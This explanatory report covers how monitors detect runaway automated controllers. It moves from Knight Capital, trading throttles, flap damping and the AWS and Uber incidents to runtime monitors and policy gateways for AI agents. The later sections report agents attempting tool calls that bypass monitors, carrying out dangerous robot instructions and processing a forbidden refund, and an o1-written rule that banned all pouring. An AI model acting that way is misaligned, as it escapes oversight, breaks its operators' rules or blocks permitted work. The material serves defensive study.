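On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept filling orders it had already filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account.

The controller was an order router called SMARS, which split customers' orders (parent orders) into smaller child orders and sent those to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

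In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on August 1, orders with this setting started Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg could no longer detect when to stop, and in about 45 minutes it turned 212 parent orders into some 4 million executions, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

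A simple count of orders might have caught this, but only with a high threshold, because Knight normally handled a very large number of orders. It accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, and SMARS alone for 1% or more. The number of executions per parent order, almost 19,000, was a much clearer sign. An even simpler test needs no statistics, because a router should never buy more shares than the customer ordered. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the parent orders were completely filled, but this information never reached the router.

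Before the market opened, an internal system also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits or generate alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

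Knight also had no procedure for shutting down a malfunctioning router. SMARS kept trading while engineers looked for the cause. The engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

### Legal limits on trading software

Trading firms face unusually detailed rules about automated decisions. The main one in the United States is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, published in the Federal Register in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It requires brokers to limit the financial exposure that can arise from their access to markets. Their controls must be reasonably designed to stop orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders that appear erroneous in price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

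This rule is mostly about size. Its provision on duplicates comes closer to measuring decisions per change, since a duplicate is a second response to the same request. The rule sets no maximum number of orders per second, and each broker chooses its own thresholds.

The rule already applied to Knight in August 2012, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

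European rules deal with the number of decisions more directly. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the second chapter of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, requires several checks before an order reaches the market. Besides limits on price, value and volume, firms must have:

- Message limits, which prevent the software from sending an excessive number of messages to submit, change or cancel orders.
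- Repeated automated execution throttles, which count how many times an algorithm has applied its strategy. After a preset number of repetitions, the throttle disables the trading system until a designated member of staff re-enables it.

Message limits cover changes and cancellations, so they can catch an algorithm that keeps revising its orders without trading. The regulation mentions no time window for the throttle, so it is more like a cap on the total than a rate limit, and a loop that repeats slowly can also reach it.

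A throttle might well have saved Knight. SMARS averaged about seven executions per second for each of the 212 parent orders, so a limit of 100 executions per parent order would typically have stopped it in about 15 seconds. That assumes Knight had counted executions per parent order, since a limit on the router's total output would have had to be far higher. The regulation lets the firm choose the number.

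Firms must also set limits, including on the number of orders, before they put a new algorithm into use. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016, as adopted) calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring at this stage. This also makes statistical sense, because a new algorithm has no history from which to estimate a normal rate.

### Do the limits work?

There is little public evidence. The best recent source is the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). It draws on a 2024 review of firms' controls, which followed a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had built the required checks into their trading, but ESMA found that practices often diverged and were "not always robust". The review covered whether firms had limits and how well they managed them, but not how many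 errors the limits stopped.

In the Citigroup case, the controls blocked 57% of the basket's value, a poor result for an order more than 7,000 times too large. The FCA's final notice to the bank (2024) describes a single pop-up alert containing 711 warning messages, which the trader was able to override without reading them all. The selling algorithm's slow pace probably did more to contain the damage. The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled the order. A low decision rate gives people time to notice a mistake, even when the rate itself looks normal.

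ESMA's guidance addresses both weaknesses. It distinguishes soft blocks, which traders can override after a warning, from hard blocks, which they can't override on their own. It also expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, because each child order can be small while the total is far too large. This check, which is essentially the one SMARS lacked, is partly meant to stop an algorithm that is stuck in a loop.

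The harm these controls cause is harder to establish. A limit can block a legitimate order, and a throttle that disables a system during a market crisis may leave the firm unable to reduce its risk. ESMA's 2015 analysis of the costs and benefits of the European rules was a forecast, because firms weren't yet working under them. ESMA now expects firms to record how often each limit triggers. That will help, but a limit that triggers often may be too strict or may be stopping many real errors. Firms would also need to record how many of the blocked orders were legitimate to tell which.

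### Rate limits for AI agents

For AI agents, the equivalent of an order is usually a tool call. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, recommends limiting both the rate and the total cost of actions, over short bursts and longer rolling periods. When an agent reaches a limit, the system should reduce its autonomy, require a person's approval or shut it down.

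One reason for such limits is that attackers can trick an agent into wasting its owner's money, for example with instructions that send it into a loop. Dehghantanha proposes measuring this as the expected cost of all the agent's actions over a fixed period while it is under attack. A rate limit caps some of these costs. If an agent may make 60 calls a minute and none costs more than five cents, it can spend at most $180 an hour. This calculation fails if a tool can transfer money, since a single call could then cost more than a month of ordinary use, so such a tool needs a limit on the amount of each transfer.

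Fixed limits are hard to choose for agents because an agent's normal decision rate varies widely. A programming agent may read dozens of files in a minute and then spend several minutes running a test. Its calls come in clusters, so a threshold that assumes decisions are independent would probably raise many false alarms. Dehghantanha suggests learning a separate baseline for each deployment, covering which tools the agent uses, how often it calls them, with what arguments and at what cost. Alongside thresholds, the review recommends models that detect loops by examining the order of the calls. An agent that calls the same tool 30 times with the same arguments is more suspicious than one that reads 30 different files, even if their decision rates are identical.

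These limits are recommendations, and Dehghantanha doesn't report tests of how many runaway agents they would catch or how much useful work they would interrupt. The review suggests that teams test their own systems by giving an agent a harmless prompt that causes an infinite loop and timing how long the automatic shutdown takes.

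## How is needless switching told apart from justified change?

In the invented log, server A leaves service and returns three times in five minutes. The controller was right every time if A really kept crashing and recovering, but every removal was a mistake if A was healthy throughout. The controller's decisions look identical in both cases, so a monitor also needs evidence about whether the situation changed.

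### Checking each switch against the situation

The most direct check matches each switch to a change that would justify it. The monitor checks A's health itself, for example by sending test requests from another network. It then looks for a failure shortly before each removal and a recovery shortly before each return, and counts any switch without a matching change as needless. Needless switches and missed ones can't cancel out here, as they can in jitter, the autoscaler metric in the previous section.

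The reading should be independent of the controller's own health checks, which may be faulty. Customer traffic is better evidence that A was working just before a removal, but it stops once A is out of service, so it can't show whether A was ready to return.

Even an accurate reading can mislead a monitor if the controllers caused the change it shows. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a proposed design for company computer systems run by AI agents, gives a hypothetical example. A security agent mistakes a surge of visitors for an attack and blocks some of the traffic. A capacity agent sees the traffic fall and shuts down machines. The security agent then lets the traffic back in, and there are too few machines to handle it. Each agent responded to a real change, so a monitor that checked only whether each switch followed a real change would find nothing wrong.

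One way to find the cause is to stop the controller from switching for a while. If the readings settle, the controller's decisions were probably making them fluctuate. This is risky on a working system, but engineers sometimes end up doing it during an outage.

### Hysteresis and dwell time

A team can limit switching even without a good reading of the situation. Control engineers have long used two methods to do this, hysteresis and dwell time.

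Hysteresis means using different thresholds for switching in each direction. Suppose a controller removes a server when more than 10% of test requests fail and returns it when fewer than 10% fail. If the failure rate varies between 9% and 11%, the server will go in and out of service repeatedly. If the controller instead waits for the rate to fall below 5% before returning the server, it removes the server once and leaves it out.

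This works only if the gap between the thresholds is wider than the noise. Readings that jump between 3% and 12% would still cause a switch every time. For pass/fail health checks, the equivalent is to require several identical results in a row before switching. If the results strictly alternate, requiring even two in a row prevents every switch.

A monitor can also apply hysteresis after the fact by replaying the controller's readings through wider thresholds. Switches that disappear in the replay were probably responses to noise.

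Dwell time is how long a controller stays in one state before it switches. A monitor can easily check a minimum dwell time using only timestamps, but the minimum also penalizes justified quick reversals. If server A returns to service and breaks a minute later, a strict five-minute minimum would keep it in service for four more minutes. It would be safer to apply the minimum only to the time a server spends out of service.

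Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, use a more flexible limit that permits short bursts of switching. In any interval of length *t*, the number of switches *N* must satisfy

N ≤ N₀ + t / τ

Here τ is the average dwell time and N₀ is the allowance for bursts. If N₀ is 1, two switches must be at least τ apart, so the rule becomes a minimum dwell time.

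The limit comes from control theory. A system that is stable in each of its states can still become unstable if it switches between them too quickly, because each switch can cause a disturbance that takes time to die down. Switching slowly enough on average keeps these disturbances from building up. But Goujon notes that this condition is sufficient, not necessary. A controller can exceed the limit and remain stable, so a breach is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

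Suppose N₀ is 2 and τ is five minutes. By minute 2, A has switched three times, but the limit for a two-minute interval is 2 + 2/5 = 2.4, so A's third switch exceeds it.

The monitor can keep one running level per server instead of checking every possible interval separately. The level rises by 1 at each switch and falls by 0.2 a minute, stopping at zero. It exceeds 2 exactly when some interval ending at that moment breaks the limit. This works much like the CUSUM in the previous section.

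Servers B to F each switch only once, so their levels never exceed 1. The rule therefore distinguishes A from the servers that the controller removed in a burst after 4:30. But it would also flag A if A had really failed three times.

A timer is more practical than hysteresis for producing long dwell times, because hysteresis would need a very large threshold. In Goujon's version of hysteresis, a controller reverses a decision only if doing so improves its objective by a set percentage. In an example with eight possible states, a threshold of 10% gives an average dwell time of about 12 seconds, while five minutes would require a threshold of about 1,000%.

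Goujon also proposes that companies track compliance with the average dwell time as one of ten governance indicators, with a target above 98%. The book presents this as a design target and reports no measurements of compliance. What the percentage means depends on what it counts. If it counts components, a company with 500 of them could meet the target while nine switched back and forth all day.

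### Scoring repeated failures

Internet operators have used another method, route-flap damping, since the 1990s. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which blocks of addresses they can reach. A route "flaps" when a network repeatedly withdraws and re-announces it. Each change adds work for routers, and an overloaded router can lose its own connections, which causes further changes.

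Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan (1998), in *BGP Route Flap Damping*, describe the method, which gives each route a score for instability:

1. Each withdrawal adds a fixed penalty to the route's score.
2. The score decays exponentially, halving after a set time.
3. If the score rises above a suppression threshold, the router stops using the route, even if the other network announces it again.
4. When the score falls below a lower reuse threshold, the router accepts the route again.

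The default settings on Cisco's routers, which Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014) list in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, are 1,000 points per withdrawal, a half-life of 15 minutes, suppression at 2,000 and reuse at 750. If each removal of server A counts as a withdrawal, the damping score and the dwell-time level develop like this:

| Time (min:sec) | Decision | Dwell-time level (limit 2) | Damping score (limit 2,000) |
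|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Remove A | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 1:00 | Return A | 1.8 | 955 |
| 2:00 | Remove A | 2.6 | 1,912 |
| 3:00 | Return A | 3.4 | 1,825 |
| 4:00 | Remove A | 4.2 | 2,743 |
| 5:00 | Return A | 5.0 | 2,619 |

Damping suppresses A at minute 4, two minutes after the dwell-time level passes its limit. The score then takes about 28 minutes to decay from 2,743 to 750, so A stays out of service until about minute 32. The controller's attempt to return A to service at minute 5 has no effect.

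This method misses slow flapping. If a server fails once per half-life, its score approaches 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … = 2,000 but never exceeds it. With these settings, a controller could remove a server every 15 minutes, 96 times a day, without triggering suppression. Villamizar and colleagues suggest separate settings for short, severe flapping and for long, mild flapping. They also suggest suppressing a route more readily if there is a good alternative. For servers, the equivalent would be having plenty of spare capacity.

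Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002) found in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* that damping can also penalize stable routes by delaying their recovery after a failure. When a well-connected network loses a route, other networks try alternative paths, announcing and withdrawing them in turn. A distant router receives a burst of messages that looks like flapping, although there was only one failure. The best-connected sites were affected most, and many operators turned damping off.

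Pelsser and colleagues responded by recommending a higher threshold. They used measurements from one week in 2010, when 3% of address blocks accounted for 36% of the messages at one router.

| Suppression threshold | Address blocks suppressed | Reduction in routing updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.2% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 1.3% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.2% | 11% |

They advise operators to set the suppression threshold to at least 6,000, or at least 12,000 to be cautious. The share of blocks suppressed is only a rough guide to the false-alarm rate, since some of those blocks really were flapping. But the higher thresholds probably spare most stable blocks and still remove a useful share of the updates.

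These numbers don't transfer to other controllers. At a threshold of 6,000, damping would suppress server A only after nine removals, two minutes apart. At 12,000, damping would never suppress it, because with removals every two minutes the score levels off at about 11,300.

Pelsser and colleagues also suggest a test mode that calculates the scores without suppressing anything. Damping then serves only as a monitor, so a team can see which routes or servers a threshold would affect before enforcing it. This check is useful because an attacker can fake flapping to get a victim's addresses suppressed.

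### The AWS outage of October 2025

The alternating health checks at AWS came late in a chain of failures. The chain began at 11:48 p.m. on October 19, in the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, Amazon's database service. According to AWS, one program produces plans that list the addresses, and three independent copies of another program apply them. Each copy checks that a plan is newer than the last one applied, but only once, before it starts applying the plan.

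That night one copy ran unusually slowly. By the time it applied its plan to DynamoDB's main address, another copy had already applied a much newer plan, so the old plan replaced the new one. The faster copy then deleted the old plan in its routine clean-up. This left the address with no machines behind it, and the software couldn't repair the problem by itself.

Going back to the old plan was also unjustified, but it happened only once, so a limit on repeated switching wouldn't have caught it. Checking the plan's age immediately before each change probably would have.

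Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. But the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its temporary claims, or leases, on many of them. It tried to renew so many leases at once that they expired before it could finish. Engineers fixed this at 5:28, but by then a backlog of network settings had built up, and new machines started without fully working connections. Health checks then began to fail on healthy equipment.

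Every switch that followed was justified by the controller's inputs, since a failed health check called for a removal and a passed check for a return. But the removals were needless given the actual state of the equipment. Replaying the health checks through the controller's rules would have revealed nothing wrong, so a monitor needed evidence from outside the health-check system.

The switching overloaded the health checks, which helped keep the switching going until engineers turned off automatic failover. This in effect tested what would happen if the controller stopped switching. The connection errors stopped, which showed that enough healthy capacity had been available. By then the damage had spread to other services. From 7:04, the failed checks had led to the termination of machines inside Lambda, Amazon's service for running customers' code, which left parts of it short of capacity.

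AWS's own monitoring raised an alarm 82 minutes after the connection errors began. A dwell-time monitor might have raised one well before that, but how much sooner depends on how often each machine switched, which AWS doesn't report. Flap damping would probably have made the outage worse, because it keeps unstable items out of service, and these machines were healthy. A team that wants to stop oscillation therefore has to choose which state to hold. An unreliable route is usually best left unused if there is another, but a load balancer that is short of capacity may do better to keep doubtful machines in service.

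### The Uber crash of March 2018

A controller can also switch back and forth between interpretations of its readings before it acts. On March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

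The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between the two several times before classifying her as a bicycle. It later changed its classification again. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without that history, it sometimes treated her as stationary and sometimes as traffic travelling along the next lane. It did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

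Even then the car didn't brake immediately. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, during which the software checked the hazard and the human operator could take over. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before the impact. Like a dwell time, the delay reduced needless reactions but also postponed a necessary one.

The NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by the operator failing to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The changing classifications were only part of the explanation, but they are a clear case of oscillation, since Herzberg was walking steadily across the road the whole time.

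A monitor could have counted how many times the software changed its classification of each tracked object. By 2.7 seconds before the impact there had been at least three changes, so a limit of three would have given more than twice as much warning as the software's own prediction. But that limit is easy to choose in hindsight, and it would have caused many false alarms if the software often reclassified distant or poorly lit objects. Uber later fixed the underlying problem more directly by having the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes.

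### AI agents that repeat themselves

Needless switching in AI agents usually takes the form of a loop, in which the agent repeats tool calls without making progress. Definitions of a loop vary. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looks for calls that return exactly the same result as before. It also describes the rule that OpenHands, an open platform for programming agents, uses to identify loops. *TIDE* (2026), a method for evaluating agents, looks for repeated cycles in the state of the agent's environment. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a "doom-loop" detector in OpenDev, a programming agent.

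| Definition | What has to repeat | When it counts as a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The same call with the same result | At the first repeat, however much later |
| OpenHands | The same action with the same result | After four in a row |
| *TIDE* | The same actions, returning the environment to the same state | When a cycle immediately follows an identical one |
| Bui | The same call, whatever the result | At three among the last 20 calls |

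A definition that ignores a call's result misses evidence of whether the situation changed. A programming agent often runs its tests, edits the code and runs the same tests again, making identical calls that return different results. OpenDev's rule would flag the third test run if all three fell within 20 calls. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 29.9% of repeated calls returned something new, so ignoring results could cause many false alarms.

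Comparing results can also cause false alarms. An agent that checks every minute whether a long job has finished will get the same answer many times. Chen and colleagues' definition counts this as a loop, although waiting may be the agent's best option.

*TIDE*'s loop ratio is the share of an agent's actions that belong to repeated cycles. The first pass through a cycle doesn't count, since the agent may be exploring. An action that leaves the environment unchanged is a cycle by itself, so an immediate repeat counts as a loop. For server A alone, the first removal and return form a cycle, and the next two pairs repeat it, so four of the six switches count as looping.

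The researchers tested 17 models on five kinds of task, including puzzles, simulated housework and online shopping. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling through holes in the ice, 63.3% of the actions of Mistral-7B, a small model, belonged to loops. For DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, much stronger models from 2025, the share was at most 0.2% in every environment. The researchers conclude that larger models in the same family consistently loop less, but their results include an exception. The 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Instruct had a smaller share of its actions in loops than the 4-billion-parameter version in online shopping (5.7% versus 36.7%), but a larger share in FrozenLake (37.7% versus 32.0%).

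Newer models still loop when they lose the record of what they have done. A long task can produce more text than a model can take in, so the surrounding software replaces older steps with a summary. On a set of programming problems, Chen and colleagues found that summarizing raised the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with at least one loop from 29.0% to 57.3%. In a separate test, the agent repeated its latest call 48.8% of the time when they deleted the record of that call, compared with 3.3% when the record was present.

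Forgetting isn't the whole explanation, because in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call whose record was still there word for word. The software also started summarizing at only 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words). Agents with more room would summarize less often.

Across six models, an average of 59.5% of runs with loops failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Difficult tasks may lead to both loops and failure, so these figures don't show that loops cause failure.

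Chen and colleagues also tested a blocker that returned the earlier result instead of executing a repeated call. Qwen3-8B's success rate was almost unchanged, at 25.3% with the blocker and 25.1% without it. In this test, then, a loop was mostly a sign that the agent was struggling, and preventing the repetition didn't help it recover.

Training worked better. When a model had repeated an action, the researchers trained it to prefer the first different, non-repeating action it had later taken in the same run. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced the share of runs with loops to 6.1% and the average number of steps from 15.0 to 4.7, while success stayed at about 26%. Some of these reductions may come from the model ending runs earlier. At points where the original model had looped, the trained model declared the task done 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6% before training. For the larger Qwen3-32B, success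 also rose, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

*RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports how a loop detector performed during real work, with an agent that runs a 16-step genetics analysis. When the agent repeats identical calls, the software tells it to stop and summarize. This happened 14 times. The loop ended in 12 cases, but only eight of those 12 steps then succeeded. The sample is small, but it suggests that ending a loop is easier than solving the problem that caused it.

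### Loops that exact matching misses

Exact matching fails when an irrelevant detail changes. An agent may reword a search slightly each time, or read lines 1 to 100 of a file and then lines 1 to 101. Two otherwise identical results may differ because they include the current time. Comparisons of state have the same problem. In the server example, if the state includes every server, A's third removal and return no longer match the earlier cycle, because B has left service in the meantime.

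The timing rules also miss some repetition. An agent that alternates between two calls never makes the same call four times in a row, so the OpenHands rule, as Chen and colleagues describe it, misses the pattern. OpenDev's detector catches it but misses long cycles, because a call that recurs only once every ten or more calls can't appear three times among the last 20.

Looser matching would catch more of these loops, but it would also flag legitimate work, such as reading 30 similar files. If a task has a measure of progress, monitoring it may work better. A programming agent that has made 50 calls without reducing the number of failing tests may be stuck, even if every call was different. It may also be doing preparatory work, so the monitor should use a generous time limit.

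Some loops can be found before an agent runs. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches an agent's source code for loops that can repeat costly operations without a firm limit. The tool reported 74 problems in 6,549 repositories of agent software, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects. In one project, the code kept calling a language model as long as its output included a web search request. The loop had no other stopping condition, and each search made the next request to the model longer.

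The 47 projects are 0.7% of the repositories, but this is a minimum, because the reviewers confirmed only problems that the tool reported. The scan also deliberately leaves out agents that make no progress for reasons that can't be seen in the code, such as a model that keeps rewording the same failed search. Catching those requires a monitor that watches the agent run.

A cap on the total number of tool calls eventually stops any loop of calls, whether or not they match, but it can be slow and wasteful. Guo and colleagues allow 200 calls per step. In 16 runs of their analysis, the agent six times used all 200 calls on a step whose output was already complete.

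## How can a monitor tell that a controller has exceeded its authority?

A complete grant of authority settles five things: who may act, which action they may take, with which arguments, in what state of affairs, and when. "The controller may remove servers" settles only the first two. For the invented server example, a fuller grant could look like this:

| Part | Grant to the server controller |
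|---|---|
| Who | The failover controller, but no other program on the same machine |
| Action | Remove a server from service or return it |
| Arguments | Any server that belongs to the website |
| State | At most three servers out of service at once, unless a person approves more |
| Time | Until the end of the month, when the team reviews the grant |

Companies usually manage permissions by identity. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) points out that such systems control who may act, but not whether a particular action should go ahead.

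The controller's removal of server E at 5:30 is wrong only because of the system's state. Servers B, C and D are already out of service, so E is the fourth. The request has the same form as the one to remove A at 0:00, and a monitor that checked each request in isolation would allow both. To tell them apart, the monitor has to keep a record of which servers are out.

A monitor can enforce a limit on server removals more safely by listing the removed servers than by counting removals. If the controller sends the same removal twice because the first reply was slow, the count rises by two, but the list gains only one server. The monitor should also include each removal in progress when it checks the limit, and drop it if the removal fails. Otherwise two simultaneous requests could both pass when only one more removal is allowed.

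### Permissions that run out

Unlike the server limit, which allows another removal each time a server is returned, some permissions can be used only a fixed number of times. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language for AI agents in which each permission can have a quota. In its main example, an agent may send a report to Alice once. A failed attempt also uses up the quota, because the monitor may be unable to determine whether the message was sent.

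When permissions have quotas, widening one can make the monitor refuse a sequence of actions it used to allow. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the monitor checks these two permissions in that order. The agent can delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up. The second permission doesn't cover B, so the monitor won't let the agent delete B, though it would let the agent delete A twice.

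Shivakumar and colleagues built a check that tries to prove that every sequence of calls that worked before a change will still work after it. They wrote 51 changes to test it. The check approved all 21 that preserved the existing sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. A change can still be unsafe if it passes. For example, raising the quota for Alice's report to two breaks no existing sequence, but it lets the agent send the report again.

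### Stopping, suppressing and inserting actions

In 2000 Fred Schneider described security automata, state machines that check each action before it takes effect and stop the program at the first one that breaks the rule. They can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations happen at a definite point and can't be undone by later events. The server limit is a safety property, but the rule "every removed server eventually returns" is not, because no single event violates it.

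A security automaton would stop the whole failover system at 5:30, leaving nothing to handle the next real failure. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later described edit automata, which can also suppress an action or insert a new one. An edit automaton could suppress the removal of E and leave the controller running, or insert a request for approval before the removal.

Editing also makes more rules enforceable. For example, a security automaton can't enforce the rule "every removal is eventually explained". An edit automaton can enforce it by holding back each removal until the controller gives a reason, then releasing the two together. The actions that have taken effect therefore satisfy the rule at every moment. However, this delays removals, which could be serious if the server being removed is corrupting data.

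Ligatti and colleagues set two requirements for a monitor. The actions that take effect must obey the rule, and the monitor must not alter a run that was already acceptable. Without the second requirement, a monitor that suppressed every action would qualify.

A practical monitor must also report its interventions to the controller. If it blocks the removal of E without reporting this, the controller will plan as if E were out of service. ContrAgent, the rule-based system for AI agents from Xiao and colleagues, sends the agent a message that identifies the violated rule and, where it can, the step the agent should take first.

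### Complete mediation

None of this works on an action that bypasses the monitor. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the name "complete mediation" to the principle that every access must be checked. In the server example, the removal of F appears only in the network's record. If the controller bypassed the monitor when it removed F, even a perfect rule couldn't have prevented the removal.

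The surest way to achieve complete mediation is to make the controller unable to act by itself. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a separate connector hold the credentials for payment systems and other targets. The controller can only send requests to the connector, which checks with the monitor before acting. The paper's guarantee excludes actions that bypass the connector, such as a direct edit to the database.

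In Faramesh, Fatmi's design, the monitor issues a signed permission for each request it approves, and the tool rejects any request without one. Fatmi reports that none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. But Fatmi also reports 99.87% "coverage" in a run with bypass attempts, and under the paper's definition, coverage falls only when an action is executed without a valid permission. Taken literally, this means about one attempt in 770 got through, which contradicts the first result. Faramesh is a company's own product, so an independent test would be useful.

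Checking each tool call can also be too coarse. If an agent can run programs, a single approved call may delete files, contact websites and change settings. The monitor then has to inspect the program before it runs or watch its actions at a lower level, such as the operating system.

### What 48 blocked attacks can show

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Aegis, a gateway between an AI agent and its tools. Before each call, Aegis extracts the text in the arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

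Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, which included prompt injection, unauthorized tool use and attempts to send data out. It raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Users would hardly notice this, because a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond.

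The delay is the best supported of these results. The gateway blocked all 48 attacks, but one that misses 6% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.6% to 2.6%. Even at 1.2%, an agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls a day would be needlessly interrupted about 12 times.

These calculations treat the cases as a random sample, but the set was curated. Its attacks were chosen to represent known categories, while a real attacker can look for whatever the gateway misses. The harmless calls included database queries, file reads and text processing, which are probably easier to recognize as harmless than a legitimate bank transfer to a new recipient. Nian and colleagues conclude only that checking and recording calls before they run is practical. The test supports that well, but it can't establish how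 many unauthorized actions Aegis would stop in use.

### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforce

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has three main parts. The trigger is an event, such as a bank transfer the agent is about to make. The check is a list of conditions, such as "the recipient is not a family member". The enforcement is what happens if all the conditions are true, such as asking the user, stopping the agent, taking a preset action or having the language model reconsider. For the server limit, the trigger would be a removal, the check would be whether three servers are already out, and the enforcement would be to ask an engineer.

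The researchers first tested AgentSpec on a programming agent, with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. They wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, probably because it leaves out two categories in which the agent ran code but didn't do the risky thing. Without those two, the share is 91%. On review, the researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run.

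The second test used an agent that controls a robot. Without rules, the agent carried out dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, including 79% of those likely to break something, but with rules it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The third test used a self-driving system in eight scenarios where it had previously broken traffic law. With rules from an earlier project on the same scenarios, it obeyed the law in all eight.

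Checking the conditions took under three milliseconds on average, while the programming agent's runs averaged 25 seconds. The results are good, but they mostly show that AgentSpec can stop risks that someone has already described.

Rules drafted by a language model did less well. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, wrote rules for the programming agent based on a tenth of the cases, and they caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. Its driving rules worked in only five of the eight scenarios. Its rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, which would have stopped the robot from watering a plant.

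### Agent-C: checking a call while the model writes it

AgentSpec checks a call after the model has proposed it. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which intervenes earlier and concentrates on rules about order. One such rule is that before an agent reads the details of an order, it must have identified the customer, and that customer must own the order. Agent-C enforces it in four steps:

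1. While the model is writing a tool call, Agent-C works out which tool and arguments the text describes so far.
2. It looks up any facts the rules need, such as who owns the order.
3. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, tests whether the trace could still satisfy the rules with this call added.
4. If it couldn't, Agent-C discards the offending text and has the model write something else.

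If the model keeps failing, Agent-C reports an error and makes no call. Commercial models don't provide all the probabilities this method needs, so with those models Agent-C rejects the whole call and has the model generate another.

The main test used simulated customer service, with another language model playing the customer. These are the results for 115 ordinary retail tasks:

| Agent | Followed the rules | Completed the task within the rules |
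|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no monitor | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with DynaGuard (a language model as judge) | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no monitor | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

In 17 further retail tasks, the customer asked for something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong model from 2025, took the harmful action in five of them without a monitor and in none with Agent-C. In one scenario, the customer demanded a refund to an account other than the one used for the purchase. The unmonitored agent tried to process it, although its instructions forbade this.

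The 100% scores follow from the design, because Agent-C never lets through a call that breaks its rules, and the researchers scored the agents against the same policies. The increase in completed tasks is more informative. It occurred partly because a task completed with a violation counts as a failure, but the agents probably also benefited from a chance to correct themselves.

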